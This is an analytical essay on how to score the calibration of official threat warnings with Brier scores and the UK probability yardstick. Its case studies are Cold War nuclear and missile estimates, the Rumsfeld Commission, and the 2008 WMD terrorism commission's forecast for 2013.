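# How well calibrated have near-term official warnings about emerging technology threats been?

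## How a threat warning can be scored

A near-term official warning is a public statement by a government body or government-created commission that a threat will or may appear within about ten years. Governments have issued such warnings about foreign missiles, terrorists with nuclear or biological weapons, crippling cyberattacks, faked recordings of election candidates and, most recently, criminals and terrorists using artificial intelligence. Budgets and laws follow from these warnings, so it matters how well they have done as forecasts.

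The calibration of official threat warnings is hard to measure because officials seldom give a number and often leave out the date. Even when an official does give a number, such as a 30% chance of an attack, neither an attack nor the absence of one is enough to prove the estimate wrong. Forecasting researchers deal with this uncertainty by scoring many forecasts together, but missing numbers and dates are harder to fix.

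### Capability forecasts and attack forecasts

A capability forecast predicts that someone will be able to do something, such as a state having a missile of a certain range or a novice using a chatbot to write working malware. An attack forecast predicts that someone will actually do it. The British government separates the two in its own methods. Its 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". For terrorism and cyberattacks, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* combines the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage.

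A group can be much more likely to acquire a weapon than to carry out a successful attack with it. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of acquiring a weapon within five years, a 25% chance of trying to use it if it does, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a successful attack is then 10%. An official who knows only the 80% figure and announces that an attack is likely has overstated the danger eightfold.

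Confusing capability forecasts with attack forecasts also causes scoring errors. A correct capability forecast can look like a false alarm (a warning with no event) because nobody used the capability, and an attack forecast can get undeserved credit from a laboratory demonstration. Attack forecasts are also hard to score because the police may act on them and stop the plot, which the scorer then records as a non-event.

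### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish calibration from discrimination in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events called 70% likely should occur. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If it rains on one day in ten, a meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

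The Brier score reflects both qualities in a single number. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A 70% forecast adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

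Suppose three agencies assess the same ten threats, and four of the ten events happen. The agencies and their figures are invented.

| Threats | Outcome | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | No event | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| One | Event | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Three | Event | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Two | No event | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.20** | **0.24** | **0.27** |

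Agency A's squared gaps are four of 0.04, one of 0.64, three of 0.16 and two of 0.36. They add up to 2.00, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.20. A is calibrated, since one in five of its 20% events happened and three in five of its 60% events. Agency B gave the base rate every time, which is how often events of this kind have happened in comparable periods. That made it calibrated too, but it did not discriminate at all. Agency C sorted the threats exactly as A did but was badly overconfident, since events it put at 95% happened 60% of the time. It would have scored better by saying 50% every time, which always gives 0.25. Underconfidence is the opposite fault, where the stated probabilities are less extreme than the record justifies.

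Exaggerating a threat makes an official's expected score worse. If an official correctly believes that an attack has a 30% chance but says 60% to get attention, the expected score worsens by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 exaggeration.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a low score does not establish good calibration, because the score depends so much on how predictable the events were. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses but about 0.07 on whether a card drawn from a shuffled pack is an ace. By Hoessly's arithmetic, stating 20% when the true chance is 10% raises the score by only 0.01 on average. Moving a perfect forecaster from events with a 10% chance to events with a 20% chance raises it by 0.07. A fairer benchmark is the score from stating the observed frequency every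 time, which equals that frequency minus its square (0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24 in the table).

It is easy to get a good Brier score on rare disasters. If some kind of attack happens in one year out of a hundred, an agency that says 1% every year scores 0.0099, and an agency that says 0% every year scores 0.0100. Comparing scores is therefore useful mainly when the forecasters answered the same questions.

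### The British probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts mostly express probability in words instead of percentages. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The government therefore ties the words to probability ranges on a scale called the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence (2023), the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence, traces the scale to its own work in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for analysts across government, now expects analysts to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability wording.

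| Term | Range | Midpoint | Squared gap if it happens | Squared gap if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

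The ranges are approximate, with deliberate gaps between them because, according to Defence Intelligence, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The midpoints are not part of the official scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest using midpoints as a crude way to turn words into scores, and the last two columns are based on this method.

On the yardstick, "unlikely" means that about three in ten such events should happen, although in ordinary speech it comes close to "no". Kent headed the board that produced American estimates during the Cold War, and in *Words of Estimative Probability* he similarly told their readers that "unlikely" left about a one-in-four chance of the event happening. If a calibrated agency makes three unrelated "unlikely" judgements, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one of the events will happen, so one surprise does not prove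 an error. If it makes ten and none of the events happens, that is a little suspicious, because a calibrated agency would get that result only about 3% of the time. "Remote chance" is a much stronger claim. Such events should happen at most one time in twenty, so even a single surprise is a reason for the agency to re-examine how it reached the judgement.

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound the evidence and reasoning behind it are. This rating is separate from the probability, and only the probability is used in the score. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

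### What a scorable warning needs

A warning can be scored if two independent readers would agree, after its deadline, on whether it came true and how likely its author had thought it was. The warning therefore needs an event, an actor, a deadline, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the event happened.

The British assessment of 2023 contains one forecast that comes fairly close to a warning that can be scored. It judged that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". This capability forecast has an event, a technology in place of an actor, a date and a probability, since "unlikely" means 25–35% on the yardstick. It lacks resolution criteria, so a reader cannot tell whether a laboratory demonstration would count, how much human help "fully" allows,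 or whether the deadline fell at the start or the end of 2025. A checkable version might give a 30% chance that, before 31 December 2025, an AI system breaks into a realistic test network and copies a named file, with no human help after the first instruction. The assessment also says that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", which has a date but no probability and no threshold for "large".

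Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried to score prose of this kind after the fact. They took 237 forecasts from fourteen political assessments, asked readers to infer a probability from the text, and had other people, who did not see the text, decide whether each event had occurred. When two of these raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. One forecast, from a 2007 American intelligence estimate, described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers respectively put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 50% and 30%. One rater then judged that Turkey had done so, while another judged that it had not.

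Deadlines in warnings can be just as vague. Wark surveyed 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. When asked what "next few years" meant, 19% chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five.

Wark's respondents agreed quite well on "probably" and "unlikely", but "could", "might" and "possibly" fell short of the 70% agreement that Wark required. For "could", only 60% of the analysts came within ten points of the most common answer, which was 50%. "May" just passed, with 73% of analysts placing it near 50%, yet writers of estimates have often used "may" without meaning to give any odds. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" and related words such as "could" and "may" for things whose odds the analyst could not estimate. The 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, in the passage reprinted in Foreknowledge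 (2012), includes a similar note on "might" and "may". A reader can therefore take a sentence to mean a 50% chance when its writer meant that the odds were unknown.

A statement that terrorists could do something by a certain year is true if they do it, and usually also true if they never try. Analysts also stack hedges. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) includes an invented but typical passage in which analysts "cannot rule out" that one group "might" confront another, which "could" provoke violence. It is hard to think of an outcome that would contradict this. Such wording may still be useful, and Kent hoped that a bare "possible", used sparingly, would prompt contingency planning. But it cannot go into a calibration table, and counting it as a false alarm is unfair to its author.

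Conditional warnings, which hold only if something else does or does not happen, are also hard to score. If the condition is never met, the warning can't be tested, and Lehner and colleagues left such forecasts out of their count. Warnings that hold "unless the world acts" are particularly hard to test, because the world always does something, and the author can credit that action if the threat does not materialize. Even in professional intelligence work, many forecasts are never scored. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 2,013 of 3,622 Canadian forecasts as probabilities.

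### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

One notorious misreading of a vague probability concerned a plan rather than a threat. In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy wanted a military opinion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, relying on a 1979 history by Peter Wyden, report in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. The conclusions of the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States, give no percentage. The last of the seventeen is that the plan "has a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, whose committee had done the evaluation, later explained that they expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy took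 it to mean favourable odds. The exiles landed on 17 April and were beaten within days.

The squared gap is a respectable 0.09 if "fair" meant 30%, but 0.36 if it meant 60%. Gray's explanation also came after the failure, and Lehner and colleagues would expect forecasters to remember this phrase as a low probability once the event had not happened.

The invasion cannot be blamed on the Chiefs' choice of adjective alone. The *Summary of Print Volume X* in the same series shows that they were judging an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom 1998) adds that the Chiefs' final report toned down the doubts of Gray's committee. Numerical estimates were not always reflected in later advice either. Officers who inspected the exiles' camp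 put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15 and reported that the landing would fail without surprise, yet the Chiefs' next report to Kennedy was still fairly optimistic.

Kent had found that even co-authors could differ this widely. In 1951 his board called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the squared gap for that sentence is anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on whose odds are used.

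### What a few famous warnings can show

Calibration can only be measured over a fairly large set of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated agency issues ten unrelated warnings at 70% each, there is a more than 90% chance that between 50% and 90% of them will come true. A record of five out of ten is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but also with a forecaster whose 70% warnings come true only half the time. With a hundred warnings, the range narrows to between 61% and 79%. There are not hundreds of famous public warnings about emerging technology, and they are not unrelated, since five officials who repeat the same belief have made something closer to one forecast than five.

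Judging warnings by the best-known cases also distorts the sample. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that people judge American intelligence by a few conspicuous failures. Congress held hearings in 2011 after the agencies failed to foresee the Arab Spring, but it has little reason to hold hearings on a forecast that came true. For technology warnings, the sample is probably skewed towards dramatic threats that never arrived. A list of warnings also omits most misses, since a miss is an event with no adequate warning.

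A few cases can still be informative when the stated probability was extreme. If an agency calls an event almost certain and it does not happen, the agency was either overconfident or unlucky, since a well-calibrated forecast of that kind would fail at most about one time in twenty. Four unrelated warnings at 70% would all fail less than one time in a hundred if the 70% was right. Single cases are also good evidence of things an average doesn't show, such as whether officials gave a date, whether they moved it when it passed, and whether they inferred from a capability that an attack would come. If capability forecasts kept coming true across unrelated technologies while attack forecasts from the same period kept failing, that would be a reason to trust the next attack forecast somewhat less, though a dozen cases would not be enough to say how much less.

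## Forecasts of foreign nuclear weapons and missiles, 1948–2017

American intelligence agencies have forecast other countries' nuclear weapons and long-range missiles since the 1940s, and the government has declassified enough of these estimates for readers to compare their wording with what happened. Nearly all are forecasts of capability. Most were secret at the time and some looked more than ten years ahead, so they are not strictly near-term official warnings, but they include dates and officials drew on them for public warnings.

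### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Thirteen months earlier, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter had told President Truman in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

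Forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became "more precise but less accurate" as analysts revised them, the CIA historian Steury writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). In October 1946, with very little evidence, the analysts expected a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953 and were "almost certain" that none was possible before 1951. In 1948 they arrived at the mid-1953 date, which they repeated on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

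On the British yardstick, "almost certain" means at least 95%, so the December 1947 forecast has a squared gap of at least 0.90. The analysts had warned in 1946 that such estimates were at best "educated guesswork". That uncertainty called for a wide range of dates, but they nearly ruled out the year in which the bomb arrived.

The analysts' main mistake was to trust prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts discounted this because it did not fit the surveys.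 The Soviets were in fact mining deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

The American bomb project was a fairly good timetable for the Soviet one, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after starting their first reactor in December 1942, and the Soviets took 32 months after starting theirs in December 1946. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, counted forward at the American pace, and arrived at January 1950, about four months after the actual test. But they treated that date as the worst case and put the likely date years later because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium.

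By the summer of 1949 the agencies had better evidence but had not changed their dates. In a State Department note attached to the estimate of 1 July, R. Gordon Arneson wrote that reliable intelligence, including proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water for reactors, now supported what had been "educated guesses". He added that military planners wanted a safe figure, so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even with that assumption, the earliest date was still mid-1950.

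The CIA had given two dates, mid-1950 and mid-1953, and could choose which one to defend. Its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written in October, compared the explosion with the mid-1950 date. Burr (2009), who edited a National Security Archive collection of documents on the test, says Hillenkoetter made the same comparison before a congressional committee that month and called the error one of "a few months". The committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 date, and one senator called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate".

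### The missile gap

Ten years later the agencies made the opposite error. The Soviet Union first successfully flight-tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, a ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km) in August 1957. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published, the agencies expected the Soviets to have ten prototypes ready for use during 1959. They judged that Soviet industry could then support 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. In footnotes, they explained that they had picked these last two quantities arbitrarily to illustrate Soviet capacity and were not predicting a stockpile. They had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile.

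In February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from the same published series, gave an actual forecast of numbers. Air Force intelligence dissented and expected far more missiles in the later years. The table shows the number of missiles on launchers at mid-year, except in the 1958 column, which refers to calendar years.

| Year | Estimate of 1958 | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force dissent | Later American estimates |
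|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 10 | | | |
| 1960 | 100 (capacity) | 35 | 35 | |
| 1961 | 500 (capacity, 1962 at the latest) | 140–200 | 185 | No more than 25 |
| 1962 | | 250–350 | 385 | |
| 1963 | | 350–450 | 640 | |
| 1964 | | At least 350 | 880 | 205–235 |

The figure of 25 comes from a September 1961 estimate, according to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*. By then American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for a year. The launchers for the first Soviet ICBM were large and easy to spot, and the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had found none when he examined the pictures that January. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for the presidency on the danger of a Soviet lead.

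In February 1960, the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961, but all their forecasts were far too high. The Army and Navy expected about 140, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. The two groups were 60 missiles apart, but even the lowest forecast was at least 115 too high. All the forecasts were based partly on what Soviet planners would need to threaten American bomber bases, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

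Some analysts revised their figures quickly. In April 1960 a group of them reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The agencies re-examined the evidence for the next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. After this review, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had lowered their figure for mid-1961 to 50, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200.

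The Soviets did build a large force, but later than the agencies had expected. The agencies had forecast 250–350 missiles on launchers in mid-1962, while a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian gives the same range for mid-1965. Almost all of those missiles were to be second-generation, and the Soviets seem to have mostly skipped the first generation.

In *What was the Missile Gap?* the CIA calls the old projections "reasonable, although erroneous". That is fair to the 1958 figures, which came with a clear warning about their purpose, but too generous to the 1960 forecast, which gave a fairly narrow range for a force that nobody had seen. The Air Force dissent noted general agreement that the Soviets could build enough missiles for 385 launchers by mid-1962. Perhaps they could have, but they chose not to, and the forecasters had no good evidence about what they would choose.

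### The 1995 estimate

In 1995 the agencies faced the new question of when a country such as North Korea might be able to hit North America with a missile. The answer mattered for a proposed missile defence system that would cost billions of dollars. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) stated categorically, in its first key judgement, that no country other than the declared nuclear powers would "develop or otherwise acquire" a ballistic missile in that period that could threaten Canada or the contiguous 48 states, which exclude Alaska and Hawaii.

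Later passages were less absolute, calling the likelihood of any Third World country developing an ICBM by 2010 "low". They allowed that North Korea might have one with a range of 8,000–10,000 km "as early as 2010", if its programme was more aggressive than was thought likely and moved faster than was thought possible. The missile it was already developing, the Taepo Dong-2, would reach only parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. India, Israel and Japan could each build an ICBM within about five years but probably would not want to.

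Critics in Congress charged that the estimate played down the threat for political reasons. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, made a narrower criticism. It said the estimate's main judgement implied 100% certainty, which the gaps in the evidence could not support. It also found that the other key judgements had no numerical probabilities, although a 1993 estimate had given one event "a small but significant chance (10 to 30 percent)".

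Congress then required an outside review, chaired by former CIA director Robert Gates. In its *Independent Panel Review* (1996), which the CIA released, the panel found no political interference. But it found the document rushed and "politically naive", and called the decision not to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully "foolish". It also wanted more attention to shorter-range missiles that an enemy could fire from a ship. On the central question, however, the panel thought the case against a home-grown ICBM threat before 2010 was "even stronger than presented". It noted that China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, both with far greater resources than North Korea.

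The forecast was correct: no new country could reach the contiguous states by the November 2010 deadline. North Korea's Taepo Dong-2 failed within a minute of its first launch in July 2006, and a later version failed to put a satellite into orbit in April 2009. North Korea first tested an ICBM on 4 July 2017, on a steep path whose height implied enough range to hit Alaska. A second test on 28 July implied enough range to hit much of the mainland.

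The auditors' complaint still holds, because a single success cannot show that certainty was justified. If the agencies had said 90%, their squared gap would have been 0.01 instead of zero, or 0.81 instead of 1 if they had been wrong. Admitting some doubt would have reduced their accuracy only slightly, and it might have spared them some of the criticism.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

Members of Congress who disliked the 1995 estimate got a second assessment in July 1998 from the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Republican leaders had nominated six of the nine members and Democratic leaders three, and the report was unanimous. It warned that North Korea and Iran would be able to "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within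 ten. It added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

The five years start when a country decides to build a missile, so the forecast has no fixed start date. The commissioners applied the same five years to Iran "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made". The forecast can therefore fit either outcome, since a country without a missile may never have decided to build one, and a country with one may have decided five years earlier. Only reliable evidence from inside the government concerned could show whether and when it made the decision, and the commissioners expected the United States to lack that evidence.

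North Korea's eventual success does not settle whether the commission was right, because the answer depends on when the decision is dated. Dating it to 2012, Kim Jong Un's first full year in power, gives about five years and supports the commission's forecast, but dating it to the Taepo Dong-2 programme that the CIA described in 1995 gives at least 21 years and refutes it.

In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Thielmann (2003), a former State Department intelligence official, tried to score the report on its fifth anniversary. Thielmann pointed out that none of the emerging missile states had yet flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM, and called the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". This verdict assumes that the report's warning period had already begun in 1998. The commissioners never said that it had, but they at least gave readers that misleading impression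 by writing that North Korea and Iran were each "even now pursuing" the ability to threaten American territory directly.

The physicist Richard Garwin, one of the Democratic nominees, had defended the report soon after it appeared. In *What we did*, Garwin (1998) wrote that the commissioners never said a threat would emerge within five years, only that these countries had the capacity to create one if they gave it high priority, funded it fully and made good use of foreign help. On this reading, the differences from the 1995 estimate were "more apparent than real". Garwin also opposed the missile defence system that many of the report's admirers wanted, and argued that analysis of a threat should stay separate from analysis of the response.

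There were also real disagreements. In 1995, intelligence analysts had called foreign assistance a "wild card", while the commissioners took it as a given. The analysts had also expected to see signs of a new programme many years before deployment, but the commissioners thought a country might skip most of the usual testing. North Korea had apparently flight-tested its medium-range No Dong missile only once before deploying it and selling it abroad. Rumsfeld therefore told Congress, in testimony quoted by PBS, that "we need to assume that there may be no strategic warning".

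On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission's report, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 over the Pacific in an attempt to orbit a satellite. The rocket had a third stage that American intelligence had not known about. The stage failed, but the surprise was good evidence for the commission's claim that the United States could miss important parts of a missile programme. The launch was much weaker evidence for the five-year figure, because the rocket carried nothing able to survive re-entry and North Korea did not test an ICBM until almost 19 years later.

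### From "likely" to "could"

The agencies adopted much of the commission's approach in their next full estimate, summarized publicly in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). The estimate still included likelihoods, but it now gave great prominence to what countries "could" do and changed the event that counted as a threat.

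| | 1995 estimate | 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Contiguous 48 states and Canada | The United States |
| Deadline | 2010 | 2015 |
| Sign of a threat | An operational missile | A first flight test |
| North Korean threat | None by the deadline | "Most likely" |
| Iranian threat | None by the deadline | "Probably" |
| Iraqi threat | None by the deadline | "Possibly" |

Dating a threat from its first flight test instead of its deployment moved the projected dates a few years earlier, as the authors acknowledged. They argued that a state wanting to intimidate the United States might need only one or two missiles and one successful test. This was reasonable, and the 1998 launch had given them new evidence. But a reader comparing the two estimates would have had trouble telling how much of the increased threat came from North Korean progress and how much from the new definition.

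In 1999 the agencies also reviewed their own record. In 1994 they had expected North Korea to begin testing both Taepo Dong missiles years earlier than it did, and they had not foreseen the third stage. They nevertheless credited themselves with correctly predicting when North Korea would have a rocket with the potential for intercontinental range. That was generous, since they had expected a different rocket to have that potential and the one that flew had failed.

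A capability statement can help someone designing a defence, because the work takes years and a government that waits until a threat is likely may start too late. But "could" gives no probability. Some of the agencies' analysts objected, near the start of the 1999 summary, that the prominence of "could" statements gave "more credence than is warranted" to developments that might prove implausible. Readers were likely to assign their own probabilities, as the analysts in Wark's survey did. Thielmann, writing in the year when the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was being discredited, complained that the statements also overshadowed better news. The agencies expected Russia's arsenal to shrink so much that the total missile threat to the United States would fall by thousands of warheads.

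The 1999 likelihoods can be scored roughly. North Korea did not test an ICBM until 18 months after the end of 2015, so "most likely" was wrong if only a missile counts. It was arguably right if a space rocket counts, because North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. The 1999 estimate also said that North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong-2 that year "unless it is delayed for political reasons". North Korea then suspended long-range tests, so that exception applied. The forecast for Iraq assumed no major political change, so it stopped applying when the United States invaded in 2003.

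Iran offers the clearest test, because the analysts disagreed and all their views were published. One group thought an Iranian ICBM test "very likely before 2015", another put the chance at better than even by then, and a third at less than even. Iran did not test an ICBM in that time. If these phrases meant about 85%, 55% and 45%, the squared errors are 0.72, 0.30 and 0.20, so the most sceptical analysts did best. Most analysts also believed that Iran "could" test a lighter ICBM "in the next few years". Iran did not do that either, but this forecast can't be scored because "could" doesn't give a probability.

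## Forecasts of nuclear and biological terrorism by 2013

In December 2008 the US Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism published *World at Risk*. The report opens with the judgement that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". This forecast has both a probability and a date, which is rare in an official warning. The commissioners thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one.

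Congress had set up the nine-member commission and given it 180 days to review American efforts against such weapons. Two former senators, the Democrat Bob Graham and the Republican Jim Talent, led it. It interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. Its mandate also covered chemical and radiological weapons, but the commissioners decided early on to consider only nuclear and biological ones, which could kill the most people. They did not specify how small an attack could be and still count, or what the world would have to do for the warning to no longer apply.

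### Intent without capability

The commissioners had good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted these weapons. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty. In the early 1990s the group tried to buy weapons-grade uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million but was swindled. In 1999 it began work on anthrax in Afghanistan under a Pakistani veterinarian, who quit over pay. The work then continued under a Malaysian who had studied biology in California and who fled after the American invasion in 2001.

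The forecasters also had evidence of poor security. A foreman at a Russian plant had stolen 1,598 grams of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to fall within the 3% margin of error of the plant's scales. In November 2007, armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African site that stores hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and spent about 45 minutes inside without reaching the uranium. American auditors found that two of the five maximum-containment biological laboratories in the United States met only three and four of 15 security standards, respectively.

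The commissioners acknowledged that the evidence of capability was much weaker. They accepted that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, and wrote that al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts pointed to "intent but not capability". The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, once released anthrax from a Tokyo roof but used a harmless vaccine strain. The commissioners' main fear was that a group would recruit a skilled biologist and improve quickly. Scarce expertise is also the central issue in later official warnings about AI and biological weapons.

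The commissioners never estimated the chance that a group would find such a recruit within five years, or that the recruit would succeed. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that they had not tried to explain how they arrived at "more likely than not". In Arms Control Wonk's *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008), the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis found most of the recommendations sound but saw no explanation of why a new era of proliferation should be imminent.

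In a January 2010 report card on the government's progress, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) gave four grounds for the forecast: terrorists were trying to get the weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organization to use them, and the spread of materials and biotechnology was giving them more opportunities. These are reasons to worry, but they are as consistent with a probability of 10% as with one of 60%.

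The director of national intelligence supported the forecast in a speech at Harvard on 2 December 2008, the date on the commission's letters to the president and Congress. McConnell (2008), in *Remarks and Q&A by the Director of National Intelligence*, said there was "better than an even chance" of an attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon in the next five years. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, later said that the commission's prediction depended on a government estimate, so McConnell's statement was probably not independent confirmation and may well have been the same forecast.

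### How small an attack would count

Sokolski signed the report but added a separate statement, *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*. In it, Sokolski did not dispute the probability but objected that the commission had spent too much of its time on terrorists and too little on states such as Iran and North Korea. Fewer than half of the commissioners had attended the commission's only classified briefing on North Korea.

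Sokolski made a more damaging comment a month later, in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Sokolski said that under the government estimate behind the prediction, an attack could be as small as a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", and a nuclear attack was "extremely unlikely". Graham answered such doubts by saying that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

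How reasonable the forecast was depends heavily on the size of the attack. *World at Risk* describes three biological attacks between 1984 and 2008. A religious cult in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars in 1984 and sickened 751 people, Aum Shinrikyo released its harmless anthrax about a decade later, and the 2001 letters infected 22 people. The table divides those 25 years into five periods and applies Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from very few cases. The rule adds one to the number of periods with an attack and two to the total number of periods, then divides the first sum by the second.

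| Smallest attack that counts | Five-year periods with one | Estimated chance for 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Any release, even a harmless one | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| At least one death | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Dozens of deaths | 0 of 5 | 14% |

These figures are crude because the list of three attacks is incomplete and starting the count in the year of an attack makes attacks look more common than they were. Still, "more likely than not" matches the historical record only if a harmless release counts as an attack. Including nuclear terrorism would change little, since it had never happened.

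Most readers of the headline probably imagined a harmful attack, and the commission's leaders, Graham and Talent, later encouraged that reading. In the 2010 report card, they wrote that an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" was likely "within a very few years".

### What happened by the end of 2013

No such attack came. Terrorists did not explode a nuclear weapon, and no biological attack killed large numbers of people.

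The events that came closest to fulfilling the forecast were mailings of ricin, a poison made from castor beans. In April 2013 a Mississippi man sent letters containing it to President Obama, a senator and a local judge, and in May a Texas woman sent others to Obama and the mayor of New York. Nobody died. On a generous reading these letters count, because *World at Risk* includes ricin among its examples of biological weapons. But the commissioners also explained that a toxin usually needs processing and a means of delivery before it can cause mass casualties, and an envelope of crude ricin can't cause them. The letters were less deadly than even the small attack that Sokolski described.

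In August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. This does not count toward the commission's forecast, because the weapon was chemical and the attacker was a state. McConnell's forecast is harder to score because it included chemical weapons and mentioned only "an attack" somewhere on the globe, without specifying the attacker. McConnell was answering a question about terrorism, so it is fairer to score the forecast as a miss, though someone who read only the forecast itself would call it a hit.

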